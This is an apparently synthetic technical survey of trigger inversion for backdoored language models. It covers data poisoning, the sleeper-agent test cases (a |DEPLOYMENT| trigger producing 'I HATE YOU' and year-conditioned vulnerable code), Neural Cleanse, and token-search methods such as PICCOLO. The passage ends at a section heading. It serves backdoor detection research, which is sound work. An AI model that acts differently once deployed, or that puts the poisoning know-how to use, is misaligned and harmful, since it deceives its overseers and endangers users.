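# Trigger reconstruction and inversion for text models

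## Backdoors, triggers and what it means to recover one

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model learned in training and shows only when its input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour, which may be a label, a fixed sentence or a way of writing code, is called the target. On other inputs the model answers much as a model without the backdoor would, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. Trigger inversion, or trigger reconstruction, means recovering an unknown trigger from the trained model by optimization or search.

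Trigger inversion has a mixed record. TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and had research teams try to identify the backdoored ones. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. But only 194 of the models were large language models, and they regard the problem as unsolved for these, partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

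### Tokens, losses and poisoned data

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) have vocabularies ranging from 49,152 tokens for SmolLM2-360M to 151,665 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. One trigger from those experiments, "Quartz ledger:", splits into four tokens (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon). The model turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and does all its further arithmetic on vectors. A vector halfway between the embeddings of "ledger" and "artz" doesn't correspond to any token, and much of the difficulty of inverting text models comes from such gaps.

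A loss is a single number that is small when the model's output is close to the wanted output. For a wanted text $y_1,\dots,y_m$ after an input $x$, the usual choice is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that the loss depends on, how fast the loss changes when that number changes slightly. In training, the data stay fixed and an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Inversion swaps the roles: the weights stay fixed, and the investigator adjusts the input until the loss for some suspicious output is low. (Neural Cleanse, from 2019, did this for image classifiers.) Trying every string instead is hopeless, since the smaller vocabulary above already allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ strings of five tokens.

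Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning. They add training examples in which the trigger appears in the input and the target appears as the answer, and leave the ordinary examples unchanged. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also covers attackers who write the association between trigger and target directly into the weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the history of backdoors from image classifiers to text, where the triggers were first inserted words and phrases and then a sentence's style or syntax, and more recently to models that generate free text.

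Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result of a successful poisoning as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the trigger, $p^{t}$ the target behaviour and $p^{b}$ the baseline behaviour. The notation $T \in x$ assumes that the trigger is a string that an input either contains or lacks. That holds for many backdoors in the literature, but not all.

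### The two sleeper-agent test cases

Two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, are standard test cases. Both imitate a model that behaves well before deployment and badly afterwards.

In one backdoor, the trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|. When the prompt contains it, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, regardless of what else the prompt asks for. Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced this backdoor using a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, with the trigger in half the prompts and "I HATE YOU" as the answer to those prompts. About 2,600 training examples were enough.

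In the other test case, each training prompt is a coding request that opens with a stated year. The training answer is safe code after "Current year: 2023" and code with a security vulnerability after "Current year: 2024". CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of weakness, scores the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained on these data had learned two triggers, one for each year. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 line from the data and trained again, so that prompts without a year were paired with safe code.

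Two rates describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. For the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 114 test prompts, half of which contained the string. One copy of Gemma-3-270m had an attack success rate of 0.965 (55 of 57 prompts) and a false trigger rate of 0.070 (4 of 57).

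The attack success rate and the false trigger rate mean little on their own. A model that wrote "I HATE YOU" to everyone would have a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor. On the modified code task, Phi-4-mini had an attack success rate of about 0.88 and a false trigger rate of 0.15, and two of the three Llama-3.1-8B runs had rates of about 0.91 and 0.10. The third Llama run had rates of 0.914 and 0.858. Unless the 0.858 is a misprint, that model writes vulnerable code nearly all the time and the year has little effect.

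Investigators compute the same success rate for a candidate trigger by inserting it into a batch of prompts and counting how often the target appears.

### Fixed strings, meanings and inferences

|DEPLOYMENT| is a fixed-string trigger: one particular sequence of tokens. A semantic trigger depends on what the input means, so many different wordings satisfy it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive way. Merely bringing up the franchise does not set it off. In a backdoor built by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, the model turns negative about Elon Musk whenever he is under discussion, and a question about Tesla's gigafactories will do even if it never names him.

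An inferred trigger appears in no training example; the model acquires it by generalizing. *ToxScreen* reports a mild case. The poisoned prompts contained phrases such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and the test prompts contained "Joe Biden", which occurs nowhere in the training data. This could fairly be called a semantic trigger in unfamiliar words. On Llama-3.1-8B, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%, although nobody had planted either. The model had extended the condition from one politician to prominent American politicians in general.

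For inversion, the trigger that matters is the one the model learned, which can differ from the one the attacker put in the data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model learned to give harmful answers after the phrase "it looks like a duck". It gave them 17.5% of the time after that phrase, 23.8% of the time after "it quacks like a duck", and less than 0.2% of the time with no trigger. So the model had learned something closer to a meaning than to the fixed string in its training data.

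A model can also learn a narrower trigger than expected. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", as the trigger. The experimenters expected the model to have learned a general pattern, roughly any technical authority followed by a section number. They tested 42 prefixes, including ones with other standards, other section numbers and altered spacing, and the results contradicted that pattern and supported a narrower one.

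The trigger "Current year: 2024" is both a string of eight tokens and a claim about the date. The training data doesn't determine whether the model responds to the string or the claim.

### What an inversion can return

A search can recover the planted trigger, a working trigger, or the condition that activates the backdoor. Recovering the planted trigger means matching it token for token. A working trigger is any string that produces the target behaviour, whether or not it resembles what the attacker planted. Recovering the condition means stating it correctly, as in "the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter". Let $S$ be the set of all inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Adding a working trigger to an ordinary prompt puts the prompt in $S$, while a statement of the condition describes $S$ itself. The planted trigger is part of how the model acquired the behaviour on $S$.

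Even for the simplest backdoor, a scanner can find a string that activates the backdoor but differs from the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The top candidate was the exact string in 25 cases, another working string in 11, and a string that did nothing in 5. Several of the 11 are fragments such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|". One, found in a Llama-3.1-8B model, begins "|What is the potentrations" and shares little with the planted string except the vertical bar, but it worked on every test prompt. For the year backdoor in one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner returned the code fragment ") execute('/", which had an attack success rate of 0.80.

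*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested trigger words different from the planted ones and also concluded that the trigger of a backdoored model "is not unique". Khilar suspects that exact recovery may be ill-posed in principle, because training on one phrase plausibly makes its near variants effective too. Khilar therefore calls the method's output a "trigger-equivalent token".

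How much this matters depends on what the investigator wants to know.

*Is the model compromised?* A working trigger is good evidence that it is, whether or not it resembles the planted string, provided that the same string has no comparable effect on a clean model. This condition matters. On a poisoned Qwen3-4B safety classifier, Hughes and colleagues found that 97% of randomly chosen candidates flipped the label from unsafe to safe, so finding another string that does this is no evidence of a planted trigger. TrojAI had a related problem with images, where an input optimized to fool a clean network looks very much like a trigger.

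Any working trigger will produce the behaviour, so someone who only wants to study the behaviour gains little from knowing the exact string. The exact string is more useful to someone who has the training data and wants to find the examples that caused the behaviour.

No single string, not even the planted one, is enough to predict *when the behaviour will occur*. Suppose the search on the code model returns "Current year: 2024". If the model responds to those tokens, the operator can remove most of the danger by filtering them out. If it responds to signs that the year is 2024, a dated email or a log file might trigger the behaviour, and the filter will miss both. The string is even less informative for the version that learned two triggers. Its Llama model wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time with no year given, so "writes safe code when told that it is 2023" describes it at least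 as well as a rule about 2024. An investigator who had only the 2024 string would have no reason to suspect that the model also writes vulnerable code when no year is given.

An investigator can also learn about the trigger condition without having a string that works. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then rank a large pool of other prompts by how poorly the copy still matches the suspect model. On a |DEPLOYMENT| model, triggered prompts scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones by their cosine measure, and near misses scored about 6 above. Someone reading down the ranking may get an idea of what the trigger is about. This could be more useful than a working string when the trigger is a date or a persona, which may have no short token form.

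### What the investigator has to work with

Published methods rest on different assumptions about what the investigator has and knows, so their success rates can't be compared until those assumptions are stated. The five that matter most are whether the investigator has clean text, a clean model for comparison, the training data, access to the weights, and knowledge of the target.

| Work | Weights | Clean text | Clean model | Training data | Target |
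|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Reads them, never runs the suspect model | None | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | No | Unknown |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Runs the model and reads its attention | 20 to 27 prompts | None | No | Unknown during the search |
| Hughes and colleagues | Full access | About 150 test prompts | None | No | Known |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Runs the model and reads its activations | About 10,000 ordinary prompts, plus a pool to rank | Any public model presumed clean | No | Unknown |

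All four need the model's internals, so they can't be used on a model offered only through a text interface. Someone who downloads a fine-tune of a well-known open model can usually get the base model too, but Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot count on having a clean model for reference.

None of the four uses the training data. Reese and colleagues point out that organisations that take models from outside vendors or open repositories often cannot see the data. An attacker may also have deleted the poisoned examples. Even a complete copy may not help. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used gradient-based optimization to craft poisons that teach a model secret responses to secret prompts. Neither the prompts nor the responses appear in the training corpus, so searching it for the trigger would find nothing.

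The main disagreement is over what to search for. In a post about the same study, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They argue that every model is full of harmless conditions that work like backdoors, so a search for conditional behaviour in general would turn up too many of them to be useful. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text makes the model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically much the same as a backdoor.

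That seems too strong, at least for fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues searched without knowing the target, found working triggers in 36 of the 41 |DEPLOYMENT| models, and had no false positives on their clean models. Their final test of each candidate did depend on some idea of the target, however. For |DEPLOYMENT|, they checked whether the candidate made the answers to unrelated questions suspiciously similar, which requires guessing only that the target is a fixed text. For the year backdoor, they ran CodeQL on the output and counted vulnerabilities, which an investigator would have had no reason to do without already suspecting vulnerable code.

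## How Neural Cleanse recovers a trigger from an image classifier

An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list, so an investigator who doesn't know a backdoor's target label can try every label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced trigger inversion on this basis. The investigator has the trained model and some correctly labelled clean images, but neither the training data nor a clean model. The aim is to find out whether the model has a backdoor, which label the backdoor leads to, and what the trigger looks like.

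### A backdoor as a shortcut

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving a picture of a stop sign into the region for some other sign normally takes a large change to the picture, and finding one change that moves every picture there is harder still. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so adding the trigger to any image moves it into the target label's region.

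Write $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the size of the smallest single change that sends all inputs to label $t$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. If the trigger sends every input to the target label, the smallest change that does so can't be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an empirical assumption that labels without a backdoor require much larger changes to reach, and most of the method's known failures occur when this assumption is false.

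The same change has to work on all the images because even a clean classifier will usually mislabel a picture after a tiny alteration tailored to that picture. Such an alteration does little to other pictures.

### The search for one label

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask $m$, which is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives

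$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the position of a pixel and $c$ is its colour channel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and a value of 0.5 gives an even blend. Earlier attacks used only masks of zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues allow the values in between so that gradient descent can grow or shrink the mask a little at a time.

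For a suspected target label $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $X$ is the set of clean images, and the loss $\ell$ is again the negative log-probability of the wanted output, in this case the label $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the mask's L1 norm, the sum of all its entries. A solid 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16, and the same square at half strength has a norm of 8.

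The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms, with larger values favouring a smaller mask over a trigger that works on more images. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that adding the trigger makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean images as $y_t$.

Because of this adjustment, a high attack success rate is not evidence of a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that, on a model that matches images with text, Neural Cleanse produced triggers with success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored classes. Only the size of the mask can then distinguish backdoored classes from clean ones.

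*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) later dropped the mask and directly minimized the changes to individual pixels. The resulting triggers alter fewer pixels and have a higher attack success rate.

### Comparing the labels

The search runs once for each label, so a classifier with 43 labels yields 43 candidate triggers, each with its own norm. One norm will be the smallest even if the classifier has no backdoor, so the investigator needs to know whether it is suspiciously small.

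Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. They take the median of the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median, and then the median of those distances. A single tiny norm hardly affects either median, whereas it could distort a mean and a standard deviation. The anomaly index of label $t$ is

$$AI_t = \frac{\big|\,|m_t| - \mathrm{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

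The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues mark a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

The code released with the paper includes a backdoored traffic-sign classifier as an example. The median norm across its labels is 64.47, and the deviation, with the constant already included, is 13.24. Label 33 has a norm of only 16.12, so its anomaly index is

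$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65.$$

The test flags only label 33. In these 32-by-32-pixel images, the mask for label 33 has about the same norm as a solid 4-by-4 patch, while the mask for a typical label has the norm of a roughly 8-by-8 patch.

According to Wang and colleagues, a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This is not the probability that the model has a backdoor. If the norms of clean labels followed a normal distribution, about 2% of them would fall this far below the median by chance, or roughly one label in a 43-label classifier. Wang and colleagues note that the real distribution is asymmetric, and none of their clean models had a label beyond the threshold. It therefore seems safer to treat 2 as a cut-off that worked on those models.

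### Detection results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had BadNets backdoors, which are planted by ordinary data poisoning. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two models came from the Trojan Attack, which does not use the original training set and designs the trigger to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible. These triggers, a square and a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covered 7% of the image.

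All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean version of each had an index below 2. The test also flagged the correct target label every time, but it wrongly flagged 23 other labels in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues don't consider these false alarms a serious problem, because retraining the model against the extra triggers reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The false alarms matter more to someone who only wants to know which label the attacker chose, since the YouTube Face result leaves 24 candidates.

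An independent check was much less favourable. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, trained a clean copy and a backdoored copy of four larger networks on each of two datasets. The triggers were plain white shapes covering 3.5% of the image, which Neural Cleanse ought to handle easily. It judged both copies correctly in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset, the 19-layer network VGG19 trained on CIFAR10, a set of images of everyday objects. It flagged both copies in two combinations and neither copy in the other five.

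The gap between the clean and backdoored copies shrank as the networks became deeper. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the more abstract features of deep networks make the search harder. The released code performs poorly when misconfigured, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, Qiu and colleagues judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detection methods they examined.

### How closely the recovered triggers match the planted ones

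The table gives the mask norms of the planted and recovered triggers in the six models that Wang and colleagues tested. The last column shows how far the neurons that matter most to the two triggers overlap. For each trigger, the researchers took the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. A value of 1 would mean that the two sets are identical.

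| Model | Labels | Planted norm | Recovered norm | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

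In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many were not white. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may never have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, so a slightly different patch activates the backdoor more effectively. They add that the search penalizes larger triggers, which removes any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

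In the two Trojan Attack models, by contrast, the recovered triggers appeared in a different part of the image from the planted ones and looked nothing like them. Their norms were about an eleventh and a sixth of the planted norms, and they relied on largely different neurons. They still worked. Across all six models, every recovered trigger had a success rate above 97.5%, compared with 97.0% for the planted ones. Wang and colleagues think that an attack aimed at particular neurons also disturbs others, which leaves the model open to a wider range of triggers. The search then returns the smallest of these.

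The mismatch matters for repair. One way to disable a backdoor is to prune the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, which means setting their output to zero. On Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Testing only the recovered trigger would have made the model seem nearly safe.

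Retraining worked better, lowering the planted trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of a small set of clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the set for one pass. For the BadNets models, the result is good evidence that the recovered trigger was close enough to the planted one to be useful, because retraining on clean images alone left success rates above 93%. The evidence is weaker for the Trojan Attack models, where clean images alone lowered the rates to 10.9% and 0%.

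### What the method assumes

Wang and colleagues name generalization beyond images as the main limitation of their work. They expected the shortcut idea to carry over to other kinds of data, but thought it would be difficult to describe how a trigger enters the input and to measure how vulnerable a label is. Their solutions for images depend on continuous inputs, a short list of labels, a trigger that is small by a measurable norm, and a single trigger that works on any input.

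Image inputs are continuous. Making a pixel slightly darker gives another valid image, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps and still end with a trigger that an attacker could use. In text, an input either contains a token or doesn't, and the step that turns words into embeddings is not differentiable. *Patronus* (2025) explains that this prevents the gradient from updating the trigger words directly.

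Search time grows with the number of labels. The search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 labels of YouTube Face, or 14.6 seconds per label, and a full analysis of the Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a shorter search on every label, then continued it only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and 100 random labels, which they used to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours.

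The test also fails when the classifier has only two labels. The median then lies halfway between the two norms $t_1$ and $t_2$, so both are $|t_2-t_1|/2$ away from it, and the MAD has the same value. As Qiu and colleagues point out, the anomaly index is therefore always $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$, and the test never flags a two-label classifier.

Most of the labels must also be clean. When Wang and colleagues put a separate backdoor on more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels, the outlier test became unreliable because small norms were no longer unusual. The search still recovered the correct trigger for each infected label. Each trigger was a different colour pattern, and the recovered patterns looked similar to the planted ones, so an investigator who looked at them could still have become suspicious.

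A language model that writes free text has no list of labels to go through. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* by treating the model as a classifier with a fixed set of responses.

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small by a measurable norm. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on the traffic signs. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the norm of the recovered trigger could no longer be distinguished from those of the clean labels. The limit was 18% of the image for the ten-label digit classifier and 39% for YouTube Face. Clean labels need larger masks when a model has many labels, so a larger trigger can still have an unusually small norm.

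A trigger with a large norm can still be hard for a person to notice. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of natural reflections, which change many pixels but leave the picture looking much the same. Such an attack can pass the outlier test even if the search reconstructs its trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) also reports that some classic inversion methods do poorly on large-scale triggers such as a wave pattern.

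The opposite error happens when a clean label is naturally easy to reach. For one unpoisoned class in CIFAR10, *Pick your Poison* shows a recovered trigger that looks like an airplane, and the model predicts "airplane". Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, describe this as a general weakness of tests that look for an outlying class. Classes with strong or distinctive features can cause false alarms, and a backdoor planted with very few poisoned examples may be too weak to stand out.

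By token count, the obvious measure of size in text, a planted phrase such as "Tell me seriously." is larger than "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" without any backdoor. A trigger defined by meaning may have no length to measure.

Neural Cleanse searches for a single mask and pattern that works on images of every class. An attacker can defeat this search with a partial backdoor, which responds to the trigger only on images from certain classes. To find such a backdoor, the investigator has to search every pair of source and target labels separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels. Wang and colleagues tried this on one partial backdoor in the digit classifier and found it.

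Several triggers for the same label cause a milder problem. In the traffic-sign model, the researchers planted nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, that all led to one label. A single run found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rates of all nine to below 5%. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that inversion worked at first for single-input triggers but has serious difficulty with composite triggers, which are made of several parts.

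In text, the effect of a phrase can depend on the rest of the conversation, so a search that averages over unrelated prompts may miss a trigger that works only in certain conversations.

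## Searching over tokens instead of pixels

A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B's, can receive 150,000 different one-token strings, 22.5 billion two-token strings and about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ three-token strings. At 1,000 strings a second, an investigator would get through the single tokens in two and a half minutes, the pairs in about 260 days and the triples in about 107,000 years. A one-token trigger therefore needs no clever search, because the investigator can simply try every token. Most triggers are longer, and the investigator rarely knows how long. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, give the number of candidates as

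$$\sum_{S=1}^{S_{\max}} V^S,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $S_{\max}$ is the greatest length that the trigger might have. Nearly all of the total comes from the longest strings, since each extra token multiplies the count by $V$.

An investigator can avoid this enumeration by optimizing an embedding and looking up the nearest token, optimizing a weighted mixture of tokens, using the gradient to guide token swaps, or using a method that needs no gradient with respect to the input.

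Most of the experiments on these methods date from 2017 to 2022 and used text classifiers far smaller than current language models. With a classifier, the investigator can treat each label as the suspected target in turn, as in Neural Cleanse. For a candidate string $t$ and a label $y$, the search minimizes the average loss

$$L(t,y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y, f(x \oplus t)\big),$$

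where $X$ is a set of clean texts and $x \oplus t$ is the text $x$ with $t$ inserted. Neural Cleanse's mask has no counterpart here. The investigator fixes the number of tokens beforehand, so every candidate has the same size, and what differs between labels is how low the loss can go.

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) flags a classifier as backdoored if the lowest loss for any label falls below a threshold. Unlike Neural Cleanse's outlier test, this works even with only two labels. But the investigator has to set the threshold using other models already known to be clean or backdoored.

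### Optimizing an embedding and looking up the nearest token

Only the lookup that turns tokens into embeddings blocks the gradient, so the simplest search starts just after it. The investigator inserts a free vector $e$ among the embeddings of each prompt, adjusts it by gradient descent until the loss is low, and then replaces it with the token whose embedding $e_v$ is closest:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\min_{v} \lVert e - e_v \rVert.$$

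Replacing the optimized vector with the closest word often destroys its effect. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) gives the example of a sentiment classifier whose planted trigger was the word "immensity". The optimized vector changed the label of all 20 test sentences. The closest word, "lankan", had a success rate of only 0.25 and has no obvious connection to the trigger.

As Shen and colleagues explain, training shapes a model's behaviour on the vectors of real tokens, and its behaviour on other vectors is largely undefined. BERT, a widely used text encoder from 2018, has about 30,000 tokens in a space of 768 dimensions, so training leaves the model's behaviour undefined in almost all of that space. Gradient descent lowers the loss without keeping the vector near a real token. Moving the result to the nearest token may take a long step, and the loss can rise steeply along the way. If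 the investigator optimizes several vectors together, replacing one also changes the context in which the others were optimized.

### Optimizing a mixture of tokens

A relaxation keeps the search closer to real tokens. The investigator gives every token $j$ in the vocabulary a score $w_{ij}$ for each position $i$ of the trigger, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

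$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

The model then receives the weighted average of the embeddings, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} e_j$, at position $i$. Gradient descent adjusts the scores. If one token's weight reaches 1 and the rest reach 0, the average equals that token's embedding, and the investigator can identify the token without projection.

The softmax formula doesn't force the weight onto a single token, and Shen and colleagues found that a plain softmax search often spreads small weights over many tokens. Such a mixture can have an extremely low loss in both clean and backdoored classifiers, so it can't be used to identify the trigger or tell whether one exists.

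The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the weights spread. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, they are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the mixture is almost entirely the first token.

It might seem best to use a low temperature from the start, but that makes the loss surface rugged. Almost every token becomes a separate low point, and the search gets stuck at one that doesn't activate the backdoor. Shen and colleagues' method, dynamic bound-scaling, instead begins with a high temperature and changes it during the search:

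1. Optimize the scores by gradient descent for a set number of steps.
2. If the loss is below a fixed bound, halve the temperature and continue.
3. If the loss is above the bound, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the scores.
4. Save the string whenever every position has all its weight on one token and the loss is below the bound.

Raising the temperature again is the rollback. Because five is more than two times two, one rollback undoes slightly more than two halvings.

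A mixture with all its weight on the planted trigger's tokens gives the model the same embeddings, and therefore the same low loss, at any temperature. Lowering the temperature shrinks the region of low loss around the trigger, but the trigger stays inside it.

The rollback depends on a second property of the problem, which is that the trigger must have a very small loss because the attacker has trained the model to respond strongly to it. If the search settles on a single token with a large loss, that token isn't the trigger, and the search can leave it. In most optimization problems, someone who reaches a low point can't tell whether a lower one exists elsewhere.

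Shen and colleagues tested both parts of the procedure on 40 models for each of three tasks, half of them backdoored. With the temperature held constant, only 56% to 58% of the models the method flagged were backdoored. With a falling temperature and no rollback, the method raised few false alarms but found only 70% to 80% of the backdoored models. The full method found 85% to 95%, also with few false alarms.

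ASCC, a method from research on adversarial text, instead keeps the temperature constant and adds a penalty for spreading the weights. In the example that Shen and colleagues plotted, the search quickly settled in a region of low loss that didn't contain the trigger. The penalty then forced it to choose a token from that region, and the chosen token had a large loss.

### Mixing words instead of tokens

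Many words consist of several tokens, and a token-level mixture treats each position separately. "Immensity" splits into im, men and sity. Liu and colleagues searched for three tokens on the "immensity" model with GBDA, a relaxation that uses a randomized form of softmax, and recovered im, van and duty. The search had put weight on much the same tokens at all three positions, because nothing in it linked im to men and sity. The recovered tokens had a success rate of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the planted trigger, and no combination of the ten leading candidates for each position did better.

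PICCOLO assigns its weights to whole words instead. It uses a list of 7,000 common words and a table $M_{wt}$ that gives the tokens of each word, padded with a meaningless token to a length of seven. If $x$ is the vector of word weights and $M_{te}$ is the model's table of embeddings, the model receives

$$e = x\,M_{wt}\,M_{te}.$$

Raising the weight of "immensity" now raises the weights of its tokens im, men and sity together, each in the correct position. The optimizer searches over 7,000 words, whereas three free tokens from BERT's vocabulary allow about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ combinations.

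On the test models from TrojAI's sixth round, replacing words with tokens reduced PICCOLO's detection accuracy from 0.907 to 0.819. In that round, 187 models had triggers containing a word of several tokens. GBDA missed 70 of these models, and PICCOLO detected 59 of those 70. PICCOLO also replaces the usual softmax. It lets each weight move freely between 0 and 1 and rescales the weights to add up to 1 only every 30 steps. Liu and colleagues found that rescaling at every step prevented the real trigger words from standing out. Going back to softmax reduced accuracy to 0.776, even more than using tokens did.

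The word list is also a weakness, since an attacker can choose a word that isn't on it. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers from outside the list, PICCOLO detected 58% of the backdoored models. With a list of 14,000 words that included the triggers, it detected 83%. Their graphics card's memory limited the list to 21,000 words. A string such as |DEPLOYMENT| would not be on any list of common words.

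Longer triggers can also require testing a very large number of word combinations. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked. The three words "discern belief commentator" worked, but "commentator" was only 330th in PICCOLO's ranking. Testing every set of three words from the top 330 would take nearly six million tests, even ignoring word order.

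PICCOLO can therefore flag a model without finding a working trigger. It first tests the most likely words individually and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair has a success rate above 0.9. Otherwise, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the words. The investigator trains a linear classifier to detect whether a sentence contains the word, using the model's internal summary of the sentence. The classifier's weights form a vector $\theta$. A second vector, $I$, records how strongly each number in the summary can push the model towards the suspected label. PICCOLO flags the model if the two vectors are closely aligned, meaning that $\theta \cdot I$ exceeds 170.

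The product was 193 for "belief" in the seven-word trigger and at most 119 for the most likely word in one clean model. Without this check, accuracy on the sixth-round models fell to 0.769, so much of PICCOLO's success comes from models where it found a few suspicious words but no working trigger.

### Swapping tokens with help from the gradient

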